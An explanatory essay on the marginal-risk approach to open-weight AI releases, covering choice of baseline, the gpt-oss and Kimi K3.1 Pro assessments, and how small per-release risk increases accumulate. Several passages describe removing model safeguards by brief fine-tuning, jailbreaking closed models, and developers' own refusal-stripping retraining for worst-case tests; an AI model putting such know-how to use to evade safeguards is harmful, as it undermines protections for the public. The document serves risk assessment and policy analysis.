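# Value judgments in the marginal-risk approach to open-weight AI models

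## What marginal risk is and how it entered the open-weights debate

The core of a modern AI model is its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Whoever runs the service can monitor how customers use it and cut off their access. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it, and nobody can recall the copies. People often call these models "open source", but the term is imprecise because most developers who publish weights keep their training code and data private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with guidance from over 100 experts.

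Open-weight models have uses that a closed service cannot easily match. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, researchers can examine its inner workings, and speakers of a minority language can adapt it to their needs. The best open-weight models are also close to the best closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the usual lag at several months.

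Open release is contentious mainly because a developer cannot undo it. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but copies on private machines remain and their owners can pass them on. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA language models leaked soon after the company offered them to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence. Faults also persist, because the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch, whereas the provider of a closed model can repair it for every user at once.

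The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. This matters because users can remove the safeguards, meaning the training and filters that lead a model to refuse harmful requests. A short round of further training on a few harmful examples can be enough. Ordinary users don't have to do this themselves, because one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for them to download, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Users can also get past the safeguards of closed models, either with "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a refusal) or by retraining a hosted model where the provider allows it. But a provider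 who notices the abuse can still intervene.

### Absolute and marginal risk

These facts explain why people worry about open release in general. They do not settle how dangerous any particular release is, and here two different quantities are easy to confuse. Absolute risk is the total risk of a given harm in the world, whatever its sources. Marginal risk is the difference in risk between the world with a release and a baseline, the situation with which somebody compares the release:

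marginal risk = risk with the release − risk in the baseline

Suppose, with invented numbers, that email fraud costs a country $100 million a year and that releasing a model would raise this to $103 million. The absolute risk with the release is $103 million a year, and the marginal risk is $3 million a year. A critic who blames the model for the whole $103 million is mistaken, as is a defender who says the model changes nothing because fraud already existed.

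"Marginal" here means "additional", as in economics, not "slight", so a marginal risk can be enormous. It can also be negative, if the release helps the people who defend against a harm more than those who cause it.

### From a policy brief to a method

The idea of marginal risk entered the open-weights debate in the autumn of 2023, when the US government was working out its position. An executive order that October directed the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. The same month, researchers at MIT published a study of what a malicious user could learn from an open model about obtaining pandemic-causing pathogens. They concluded that society had to avoid the spread of model weights, in effect recommending against open release.

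In December 2023 a group mostly from Stanford and Princeton proposed a different starting point. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, wrote that the critical question was how much open models add to risk relative to closed models or to older technologies such as search engines. ("Foundation model" is their term for a large general model that others adapt to many uses.) The brief grew out of a workshop that September, as the group recounted in a blog post, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*

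In the brief, Bommasani and colleagues argued that the hard part of a disinformation operation is getting text in front of people, and that producing the text is comparatively easy. On bioweapons, they noted that the "dangerous" information studies had drawn out of models was also in Wikipedia and US National Academies publications, and that an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it. They found that rigorous evidence of marginal risk was quite limited, but added that this did not mean there was no risk. Sexual imagery was the exception, because open image models had already made it easier to create sexual pictures of real people and of children, and closed models had relatively effective safeguards against this.

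Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) published a longer paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which most later uses of the method rely on. The 25 authors, from universities, companies and civil society, asked what additional risk society faces because of open models "relative to pre-existing technologies, closed models, or other relevant reference points". They then laid out a procedure for answering that question for deliberate misuse.

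### The six steps

The procedure draws on threat modelling, the computer-security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. An analyst considers one kind of misuse at a time. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples. The first was automated vulnerability detection, in which software searches other software for flaws an intruder could exploit. The second was digitally altered non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of real people created without their consent.

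The analysis starts with *threat identification*. The analyst specifies the misuse, how it would be carried out, and who would do it, because a lone hacker and a government have very different means. For vulnerability detection, the possible attackers range from individual hackers to states. For intimate imagery, they are mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who target people they know as well as public figures. The threat has to be defined narrowly. For example, writing malware is a separate threat from detecting vulnerabilities, although researchers often group both under "cybersecurity".

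Next the analyst asks how much *existing risk* there is without open models. Attackers have long had tools for finding software flaws. "Fuzzers", which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, are decades old, and attackers also use Metasploit, a free kit for testing defences. Attackers have a natural advantage too, since they need only one flaw and the defender must guard against all of them. People were already making altered sexual images with Photoshop and later with face-swapping software. Users of a single Telegram bot generated more than 100,000 sexualized images of women with techniques that predate foundation models.

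*Existing defences* come third. Software firms use several layers of protection so that one flaw does not expose the whole system, run the detection tools on their own code, and pay outsiders who report flaws. Defences against intimate imagery are weaker. The software that generates it runs on ordinary consumer devices and has spread widely, so most of the effort goes into limiting distribution of the images. Platforms can remove them, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinates takedowns across platforms.

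The analyst looks for *evidence of marginal risk* only at the fourth step, where the two cases differ. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether they relied on open models. It was also unclear whether closed models were much safer, since a provider cannot easily tell whether a request to find a flaw in code comes from an attacker or the code's owner. When the team gave ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 the same faulty code, both found the flaw. There was plenty of evidence of marginal risk from intimate imagery. People had adapted open image models to produce pictures of specific individuals, non-experts could use the adapted models far more easily than Photoshop, and the pictures had harmed real people.

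The fifth step is to assess the *ease of defending* against any danger the release adds, since new dangers prompt new defences. Like intruders, defenders can use language models. Researchers had already used them to extend the coverage of a popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access to their own systems than intruders do. The prospects for defending against imagery were poor. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so preventing people from getting them is generally infeasible. Cracking down on models adapted to make such images, and on the distribution of the images, looked feasible, though anonymous and encrypted channels would limit the effect.

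Last, the analyst writes down the *uncertainties and assumptions*. The verdict on vulnerability detection depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and spend money on using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In the imagery case, robust safeguards for future models might lower the risk, but people would go on misusing the models already released.

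Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for automated vulnerability detection and considerable for intimate imagery. Both are preliminary judgments from February 2024, about models from the generation of Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion XL. The first is now dated, because by early 2026 AI agents could find previously unknown flaws in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) adds that an AI agent placed among the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025. This progress alone does not establish that an open release carries high marginal risk, since defenders have the same capability and neither document separates what open-weight models add from what closed ones do. But nobody can apply the 2024 judgment to 2026 models without going through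 the steps again. Kapoor and colleagues expected this, and presented their procedure as a way to track risk as capabilities improve.

### A survey of seven studies

In the same paper, Kapoor and colleagues also identified seven misuses that people commonly associate with open models, picked one earlier study of each, and checked how far it covered the six steps. Six of the seven studies did not fully cover them.

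The gaps mostly concern the comparison. Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient) described the threat clearly and showed that language models could write such emails at scale, but it did not examine whether the emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. The MIT study of pathogens, by Gopal and colleagues, did not compare the model with what a person could find on the internet. The only complete analysis was by Thiel and colleagues (2023), who studied child sexual abuse material. They found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of such material on the forums they examined, which provided a baseline. They also traced most of the computer-generated material to the openly available Stable Diffusion models, and described how the images could burden moderators and police and where the possible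 defences fall short.

Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but does not by itself show that open models increase the risk to society. This caution deserves some weight because they chose the studies themselves, one for each misuse, and did not require that a study be designed to compare open models with anything. Hazell, for example, could correctly assess whether models write good phishing emails without making such a comparison. The survey is therefore good evidence that, in early 2024, the literature lacked the comparison needed to make a case for restricting open weights, but it is not evidence that the comparison would favour open release.

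### The case for the method

The pathogen study is also the best example of why to ask about marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues called it a cautionary tale in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a blog post with the same title as their paper. OpenAI and the research institute RAND ran follow-up studies that added the comparison the MIT team had left out, between people who had a language model and people who had only the internet. The people with the model were not significantly better in either study at finding the information needed for a bioweapon. These results did not prove the models harmless, because a real difference can fall short of statistical significance. The comparison was still useful, because without it one side could keep citing alarming outputs while the other kept replying that the information was on Wikipedia.

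The marginal-risk method is useful because it makes people state their assumptions. Two researchers who disagree about phishing may find that one is talking about the quality of the emails and the other about spam filters, and they can then investigate the filters. It also avoids blaming new models for existing dangers, which matters for policy because banning a model does little about a harm that people can cause just as well without it. And it requires an analyst who compares an open release with a closed one to examine how well the closed model's safeguards work, rather than assume that they do.

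Another reason to consider marginal risk is to keep restrictions proportionate. Restrictions on open weights do some harm to research, competition and privacy, which is hard to justify where a release adds no risk. They can also fail to cover the models that cause harm. Bommasani and colleagues observed that licensing rules for models with very large training runs would not apply to the image models behind the best-documented harms, because those take far less computing power to train. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, use marginal risk to scale precautions. They want the most intensive testing for an open release that exceeds the best closed models, and lighter measures for one well below them. OpenAI's researchers reasoned similarly before the company released open weights in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case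 Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they gave more weight than in earlier releases to the change in harmful capability relative to existing technology, because a developer can do so little after release.

The method does not always favor open models, and one of its first two applications led to a finding of considerable risk. Its designers did not offer it as a complete rule for deciding on releases. They hoped it would bring more facts into the debate, but doubted that evidence would ever resolve the underlying philosophical disagreements.

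Experiments can settle only some of the inputs to a marginal-risk estimate. Researchers can measure whether people with a model outperform people with a search engine, or what share of the images on a forum came from a particular family of models. But someone has to decide which baseline to compare against, whose losses to count, and what to assume where the evidence runs out. The resulting estimate may look like a measurement even though it depends on these choices.

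## How the choice of baseline changes the answer

Kapoor and colleagues left the choice of baseline to the analyst, and analysts and companies have since used at least seven baselines. The choice can decide the result, because even when everyone agrees on the facts, a release may more than double a risk relative to one baseline but raise it by only a tenth relative to another.

### Seven baselines

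Some evaluators give the same questions to a model and to human experts and compare the scores. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) include this "human" baseline in their list of comparisons for advanced AI in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. The result depends on which people take the test, and Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that human baselines must become more rigorous and transparent before they allow meaningful comparisons. The baseline also shows only whether a model could stand in for an expert, but the worry about misuse is how much more someone without access to an expert could do with the model's help.

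Comparing with web search, as OpenAI and RAND did in their pathogen studies, addresses that worry more directly. This comparison measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should focus on measuring uplift with human participants, whereas current practice relies largely on fixed tests of the model alone. The comparison with web search has become harder to run cleanly because search engines now show AI-written answers above the links, so a group given only the internet also has AI unless researchers block those answers.

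A third option is to freeze the baseline at a date, usually 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, reports in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before taking safeguards into account. The advantage is that every model is compared with the same baseline.

Developers can also use their own previous model as the baseline, which is convenient because they can run identical tests on both models. The UK government's AI safety institute made this kind of comparison in 2024 when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the previous model may be a poor baseline if it was far behind or far ahead of what other companies already offered.

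The same model kept closed is the baseline that best fits the dispute over open weights, because it separates the effect of publishing the weights from the effect of the model existing at all. It is also the hardest baseline to study with ordinary tests, because the model has the same abilities either way and the difference is in the developer's control over how people use it.

Another baseline is the best model already available, and Williams and colleagues found versions of it at several companies. Microsoft, for example, considered a model's uplift over existing tools, including the open-weight models available at the time. An analyst who uses this baseline still has to decide whether "available" covers closed models, which attackers can use only through a service that may block them.

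The last baseline is the model that a rival is about to release. Because that model does not exist yet, the comparison rests on a forecast of what another company will do. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 included a competitor clause of this sort, which applied if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of the policy's danger thresholds.

### One release, three correct answers

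An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the yearly chance of some serious attack would be 1.0% in a world without AI and is 1.8% with today's models. If a company offers its new model as a closed service, the chance rises to 1.9%, and if it releases the weights, to 2.1%.

| Baseline | Yearly chance in the baseline | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 1.1 percentage points |
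| Today's models | 1.8% | 0.3 points |
| The new model, kept closed | 1.9% | 0.2 points |

All three answers are correct. Of the 1.1 points in the first row, 0.8 were there before the company did anything, 0.1 comes from the new model being in use at all, and 0.2 comes from publishing its weights. An opponent of the release can truthfully say that AI, including this model, more than doubles the chance of an attack, and a supporter can truthfully reply that publishing the weights raises that chance by about a tenth.

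Accounting for a rival's expected release lowers the estimate further. Suppose a rival is certain to publish equally capable weights in three months, after which the first company's weights make no difference. The first release then raises the risk by 0.3 points for only a quarter of the year, an average of under 0.08 points over the full year. If the rival is only 50% likely to publish, the average is about 0.19 points. The new model and the harm people can do with it are the same in both cases.

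The table has no row for human performance or for the developer's previous model, because those baselines compare abilities, not the yearly chance of an attack. Estimating that chance from a test score requires further assumptions about who would attack, what else they need and what would stop them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that evaluators routinely leave the assumptions about attackers implicit. This also makes the baseline unclear, since a government laboratory and a lone amateur have very different abilities without the model. In practice, nobody has the four percentages for a real model, and developers draw conclusions about marginal risk from test scores.

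### gpt-oss and a baseline that moved

The most detailed public attempt concerns gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can retrain such a model to make it more dangerous, so OpenAI's researchers did this themselves in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed that the attacker was a technically skilled team with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, able to retrain the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, but not to build a similar one from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competitions. They did not release either version.

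OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its closed model o3. On the company's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though not by much. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on the hands-on questions, did slightly better than DeepSeek at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and was clearly ahead of the other open models only on a new test built from unpublished protocols. On four more tests run by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with a browser.

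The retrained model scored below o3 on every hacking test. The gap on professional-level challenges was 3 percentage points, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). No model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. The researchers concluded that the release might slightly expand what people could do with open models in biology, but that it did not significantly advance the frontier and that its marginal risk was small.

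OpenAI's assessment was careful for its time, and its conclusion follows from the comparison it chose, but the baseline changed during the work. At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. When Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through, OpenAI added them and found in follow-up comparisons that both were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. It then cited their progress as the reason gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. Had OpenAI finished the assessment a little earlier, the same weights would have looked more like an advance.

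How the researchers measured the baseline also mattered. They retrained gpt-oss for misuse but not the three open models, as they acknowledged, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get from those models and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 probably understated what gpt-oss added, because the biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the public service. If o3's safeguards stop even some attackers, those people gain more from gpt-oss than the difference in scores shows.

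Even "human level" can have more than one meaning. On the test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, every model outscored the expert at the 80th percentile, who got 63%. But no model reached 80%, the experts' score when their most common answer to each question is used. The same test could therefore be cited as evidence that AI had overtaken the experts or that it had not.

Small leads deserve little weight here. The one-point lead of gpt-oss over o3 does not appear in the model card, where o3 still scores highest on the hands-on test. Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. The company's two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and the margin of error on some of the tests is several points wide.

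The study has no result for the first row of the invented table, because OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with current models and with experts, and did not test what a novice could do with it that a novice in 2023 could not. They did test whether the model reached the company's "High" capability level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and found that it did not. This test measures the model's capability without comparing it to a baseline, and they advised others to run one too, in case small increases in risk add up over successive releases.

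### Kimi K3.1 Pro and four comparisons

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released a much more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in The Next Web article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data so that the open release would not go beyond what freely available models could already do. K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

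Whether K3.1 Pro's score of 81% is reassuring depends on the baseline. A version that Moonshot trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, so the precaution lowered the score by 9.5 points and doubled the share of tasks that the model fails. Its predecessor K3, also an open-weight model, solved 33.3%, almost 48 points less than K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, and Moonshot also placed K3.1 Pro behind the best closed models.

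The precaution matters more than 9.5 points might suggest, because it put K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash when it would otherwise have been ahead. Measured against the best open model already available, which was the baseline Moonshot had in mind, the cuts kept the release from advancing the frontier on this test. That is a real achievement, but danger could still have increased a lot since K3 came out, because DeepSeek's model is part of that increase and the comparison takes it as given.

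The version without the cuts is an unusual baseline because nobody outside the company had it, so it was not part of the existing risk. Comparing with it measures how well a safeguard works. That can help a developer choose between two versions to publish, but it cannot show that publishing either is safe. OpenAI had attempted a similar comparison for gpt-oss, but without an otherwise identical model. It used o4-mini, which was trained on about twice as much of certain biology data, and found no clear effect on the biology scores.

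Moonshot's timetable also briefly created a baseline that is usually hypothetical, in which the same model exists but its weights are closed. On Kimi, its product site, the company announced that K3.1 Pro was available immediately through its apps and programming interface, and that the weights would follow by 4 November. The score of 81% doesn't measure what changed when the weights came out, because the published weights are just as good at exploiting software. Estimating that change would require knowing how many attackers Moonshot's service had turned away or caught, and how many of those could run the weights themselves. The second number may be small at first, because running a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters takes a great deal of hardware, although other companies can host it.

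### What companies compare with

Developers' frontier safety policies set out how they will test and safeguard their most advanced models. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed these policies to see what the companies meant by marginal risk. The paper divides baselines into two groups. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems and might include only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. In the invented example, the pre-AI baseline is 1.0% and the post-AI baseline is 1.8%.

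Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which of the two baselines they used. This matters because a statement such as "the model adds little risk" can be true relative to one baseline and false relative to the other. They worry in particular about a drift toward post-AI baselines, under which each model can seem to add little risk while the total becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it is unacceptably high.

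The policies support this finding. Anthropic used both kinds of baseline in one policy. It used 2023 as the reference for judging how dangerous a model was before safeguards, and it treated rivals' models as a possible reason to reconsider which safeguards to require. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other advanced models. Amazon asked whether a model gave material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", and Williams and colleagues could say only that this *might* include other models. Policies also change quickly. In February 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a broad provision about what other developers do. By September it had dropped that provision but kept a narrower comparison with publicly available models that have weaker security.

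The term "marginal risk" is also defined differently in different sources. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts "static historical standards", such as a 2023 baseline, with "marginal risk assessments", by which it means comparisons with what is possible now. Alaga and Chen count both as marginal risk. A company that follows the Forum's usage and promises to assess marginal risk has therefore chosen the post-AI baseline, though its readers may not notice.

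According to the Forum, a fixed date provides consistency, but it could hold back a careful company while less careful ones proceed, and it doesn't account for threats that change for reasons unrelated to AI. A moving baseline, it says, keeps up with events but lets one irresponsible release shift the baseline for everyone. These reasons concern fairness between competitors, the downsides of caution, and who should bear the consequences of someone else's recklessness, rather than which baseline is more accurate.

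### Is the choice a value judgment?

For one kind of decision, the baseline is a technical setting that is harmless as long as people report it. Suppose the company in the invented example is choosing between shelving its model (1.8%), offering it as a closed service (1.9%) and publishing the weights (2.1%). It can subtract any baseline from all three figures and the gaps between them stay the same. If it simply weighs the risk of each option against the benefits, it doesn't need a baseline at all.

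That changes as soon as someone sets a limit. Suppose the rule is that a release may add at most 0.5 points:

risk with the release − baseline ≤ 0.5 points

which is the same as

risk with the release ≤ baseline + 0.5 points

The rule allows a total risk of up to 1.5% with the pre-AI baseline and up to 2.3% with today's models as the baseline. Choosing a baseline therefore also means choosing how much total risk is acceptable, and experiments can't determine what that level should be.

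Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a possible limit on how many percentage points AI may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. To apply it, a company would first have to decide what baseline to measure the increase from. They also observe that the criteria people use for acceptable risk can reflect a particular ethical viewpoint, which people rarely make explicit. They were discussing types of criteria, such as a numerical limit or a duty to use the best available technology, but the observation applies at least as well to baselines. Some older industries avoid the difficulty by limiting the risk itself. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, regardless of the risk from other plants.

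The answer depends just as much on whose options the analyst considers. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the concept for excusing unacceptable risks, and a commenter worked through an extreme example. Each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such system has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds just 2.88 percentage points.

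Each of the three developers can make this calculation about itself, treating the other two's decisions as fixed, and each will get 2.88 percentage points. The three results add up to less than 9 points, although the danger is close to 90%. The arithmetic is correct, but the rest of the risk can't be attributed to any single developer's decision. It would be counted only by someone who could stop all three, such as a regulator or the developers acting together. The commenters noted that the calculation leaves out this possibility of coordination. The example is about building dangerous systems, not publishing weights, and its probabilities are made up, but the same thing happens whenever one developer's model can substitute for another's.

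In the four-number example, the company is right that its decision concerns 0.2 or 0.3 points. A regulator with authority over all of next year's releases is deciding about a larger difference, between a year with those releases and a year without them. Even if everyone acted together, they could no longer get back to 1.0%, because nobody can recall the weights already released. But they could withdraw closed models or spend more on defences, so they need not treat the whole 0.8 points as fixed.

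### What philosophers say about harm

Philosophers face a similar problem in defining harm. On the counterfactual account, an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. On the temporal account, it harms them if it leaves them worse off than they were before. Moralised accounts use what people are entitled to as the baseline, so a person can be harmed by not getting a protection they were owed. On non-comparative accounts, causing certain bad states, such as pain or injury, is harm whatever the alternative would have been.

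These accounts of harm to people parallel marginal risk fairly closely, although marginal risk concerns the chance of harm. A comparison with the world as it would be without the release uses a counterfactual baseline, and a comparison with 2023 uses a temporal one. Comparing open weights with a well-guarded closed model, on the grounds that the public is owed those safeguards, uses a moralised baseline. Absolute risk is closest to a non-comparative view.

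Each of these accounts has well-known problems that also affect marginal-risk baselines. The temporal account mishandles gradual change. A patient with a worsening disease may be sicker after a treatment than before it, even though the treatment helped. Likewise, using a 2023 baseline attributes to a new model any rise in attacks that would have happened anyway. A moralised baseline requires prior agreement about what people are owed, which is missing in the dispute over open weights.

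The counterfactual account has a problem when several causes are each sufficient for the harm. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter made a difference, since the victim would have died anyway, but it is absurd to conclude that nobody harmed the victim. Parfit answered that the two harm the victim together. Meta's 2025 policy raises the same problem because it reserved its "critical" level for models without which a threat scenario would not occur. If two developers publish equivalent weights on the same day, neither model meets that description, even if the two together make the scenario possible.

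### The actual alternative

Defenders of post-AI baselines have a good reply. They argue that a release should be compared with what would happen without it, because a decision can change only the future. The 0.8 points that earlier models added will remain whether or not the company publishes, so on this view it is a mistake to count them against the release.

The reply is strongest where a fixed baseline would block an improvement. Suppose releasing an open-weight model would help defenders enough to lower the yearly chance of an attack from 1.8% to 1.7%. That is still 0.7 points above the pre-AI baseline, so a limit of 0.5 points would rule out the release, even though rejecting it would leave everyone in more danger. When a developer is deciding about one model, or a regulator is ruling on one application, and everyone else's behaviour is fixed, the right baseline is therefore the risk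 if the model is not released, rather than the pre-AI risk.

Other fields also judge a new system's safety by comparison with what already exists. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) proposes assessing an AI system against the existing process that it would replace. European transport regulators have a principle, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. In these cases, though, the new system usually replaces the old one and ends its risks, as when a railway installs new signals. Earlier models stay in circulation after a company releases new weights, so a release that is no riskier than existing models can still increase the total risk. *MARIA* also mentions that long-standing systems are sometimes considered safe only by convention. The same is true of an open-weight model that serves as a baseline merely because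 someone has already published it.

A more serious difficulty is that the developer partly controls the baseline. Moonshot could have published K3.1 Pro with the hacking material left in, published it without, or kept it closed. If the baseline is whatever the company would otherwise have done, a company with reckless plans can present any less reckless release as a reduction in risk. Avoiding this requires considering all the company's options, including the cautious ones, and therefore answering the case for keeping the weights closed on its merits. Forecasts about rivals have a similar weakness, because rivals may base their decisions on forecasts about the company.

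Some questions are not about a single decision, so the reply doesn't apply to them. A government deciding how much to spend on defending hospitals against cyberattacks needs the total of 2.1%, and to work out how much of that is due to AI, it needs the comparison with 1.0%. The same comparison matters to anyone judging whether the policies of the past three years were wise. For a legislature writing a rule for every release over the next decade, the actual alternative is a decade under some other rule, which is different from the alternative for a company with one model to publish.

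## How small increases add up over successive releases

Most marginal-risk assessments cover a single release. When analysts compare each new model with the models already available, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single assessment showing it. A legislature writing a rule for ten years of releases therefore needs to know how much risk could accumulate even if developers always comply.

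### A limit on each step is not a limit on the total

Call the risk before a series of releases R₀, the risk after the first release R₁, and so on up to Rₙ, and assume for now that only the releases change it. If analysts compare each release with the world that the previous one left, the marginal risk of the first is R₁ − R₀, that of the second is R₂ − R₁, and the sum over the whole series is

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

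When the marginal risks of successive releases are added together, the intermediate risk levels cancel out, leaving the total change since the start. If each release may add at most L percentage points, a starting risk of R₀ can rise to R₀ + n × L after n releases. Such a rule doesn't limit the number of releases, so the only limit on the total risk is that a probability cannot exceed 100%.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a serious attack starts at 1.0% and regulators accept any release that adds less than 0.5 percentage points. Twelve releases then each add 0.3 points.

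| Release | Added by this release | Added since the start | Yearly chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 1.3% |
| 6th | 0.3 points | 1.8 points | 2.8% |
| 7th | 0.3 points | 2.1 points | 3.1% |
| 12th | 0.3 points | 3.6 points | 4.6% |

All twelve releases comply with the rule, and the yearly chance ends at 4.6 times its starting level. If regulators had capped the total increase at 2.0 points, the first six releases would have used 1.8 points and the yearly chance would have stopped at 2.8%. The seventh release would have exceeded the cap because of the six before it, even though it adds no more danger than the first.

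The total can grow faster still if regulators write the limit as a percentage of the current risk. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and each release may raise it by a tenth of its current level, the first release can add only 0.1 percentage points, but the permitted increase grows along with the risk. The yearly chance can reach 3.1% after twelve releases and 9.8% after twenty-four. Koessler and colleagues advise against stating increases as percentages for another reason, which is that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

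Small steps are also hard to measure. If the available tests can detect only increases of 0.4 points or more, analysts may report no significant increase for each of twelve releases while the total rises by 3.6 points. Random errors in the twelve estimates would partly cancel, but consistent errors would add up. If analysts understate every step by 0.1 points, they will miss 1.2 points in total.

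The example describes what a step-by-step rule permits, not necessarily what real releases have done. Nobody has measured the total increase for real models. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that shifting baselines may let absolute risk rise across the industry undetected. They list how to measure this accumulation as one of the field's unsolved problems.

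### Splitting a step and sharing it out

A model that would add 0.9 points fails the 0.5-point limit. But its developer could first publish a weaker version that adds 0.3 points, then a better one that adds another 0.3, and finally the full model. Each release passes, and the yearly chance still ends up 0.9 points higher. The developer may not intend to evade the rule, since software is commonly sold with frequent, modest updates.

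Regulators could prevent this by leaving a company's own earlier models out of its baseline. Koessler and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether a baseline should include those models or only competitors' models. If the baseline excludes them, the second version counts as an increase of 0.6 points and fails. But if three companies each publish one of the three versions, each company has added only 0.3 points and all three versions pass.

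The steps also come faster when there are more developers. Four companies that each publish three models a year would make the example's twelve releases in one year, and each could truthfully say that it had added less than a point. Williams and colleagues describe a similar "boiling frog" problem, in which several companies weaken their safeguards a little, each reasonably judges its own contribution to be small, and nobody notices the growing total. They think this is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total.

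A yearly limit on the increase in risk, shared by all developers (say, one point in total), would hold however many developers there were and however they split increases across releases. It would not cap total risk, which could still rise by ten points in ten years, although people would have more time to notice and respond.

### When the steps add up to less

Adding up the increases from each release can overstate the total risk, because models can substitute for one another. A fraudster who can choose among twelve models doesn't do twelve times as much harm as one who has a single model. Suppose two developers publish equally capable models, either of which alone would raise the yearly chance of a given harm from 1.0% to 1.3%. Each adds 0.3 percentage points compared with a world that has neither. If the models are perfect substitutes, the two together also add only 0.3 points, so summing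 their separate increases counts the same risk twice.

The formula avoids this mistake by comparing the second model with a world that already has the first, so the second release adds no risk. If the industry released equivalent models twelve times, the risk would stay at 1.3%. Replacement is less reassuring when each model is more capable than the last, because the marginal risk then comes from what the new model can do that the old one could not.

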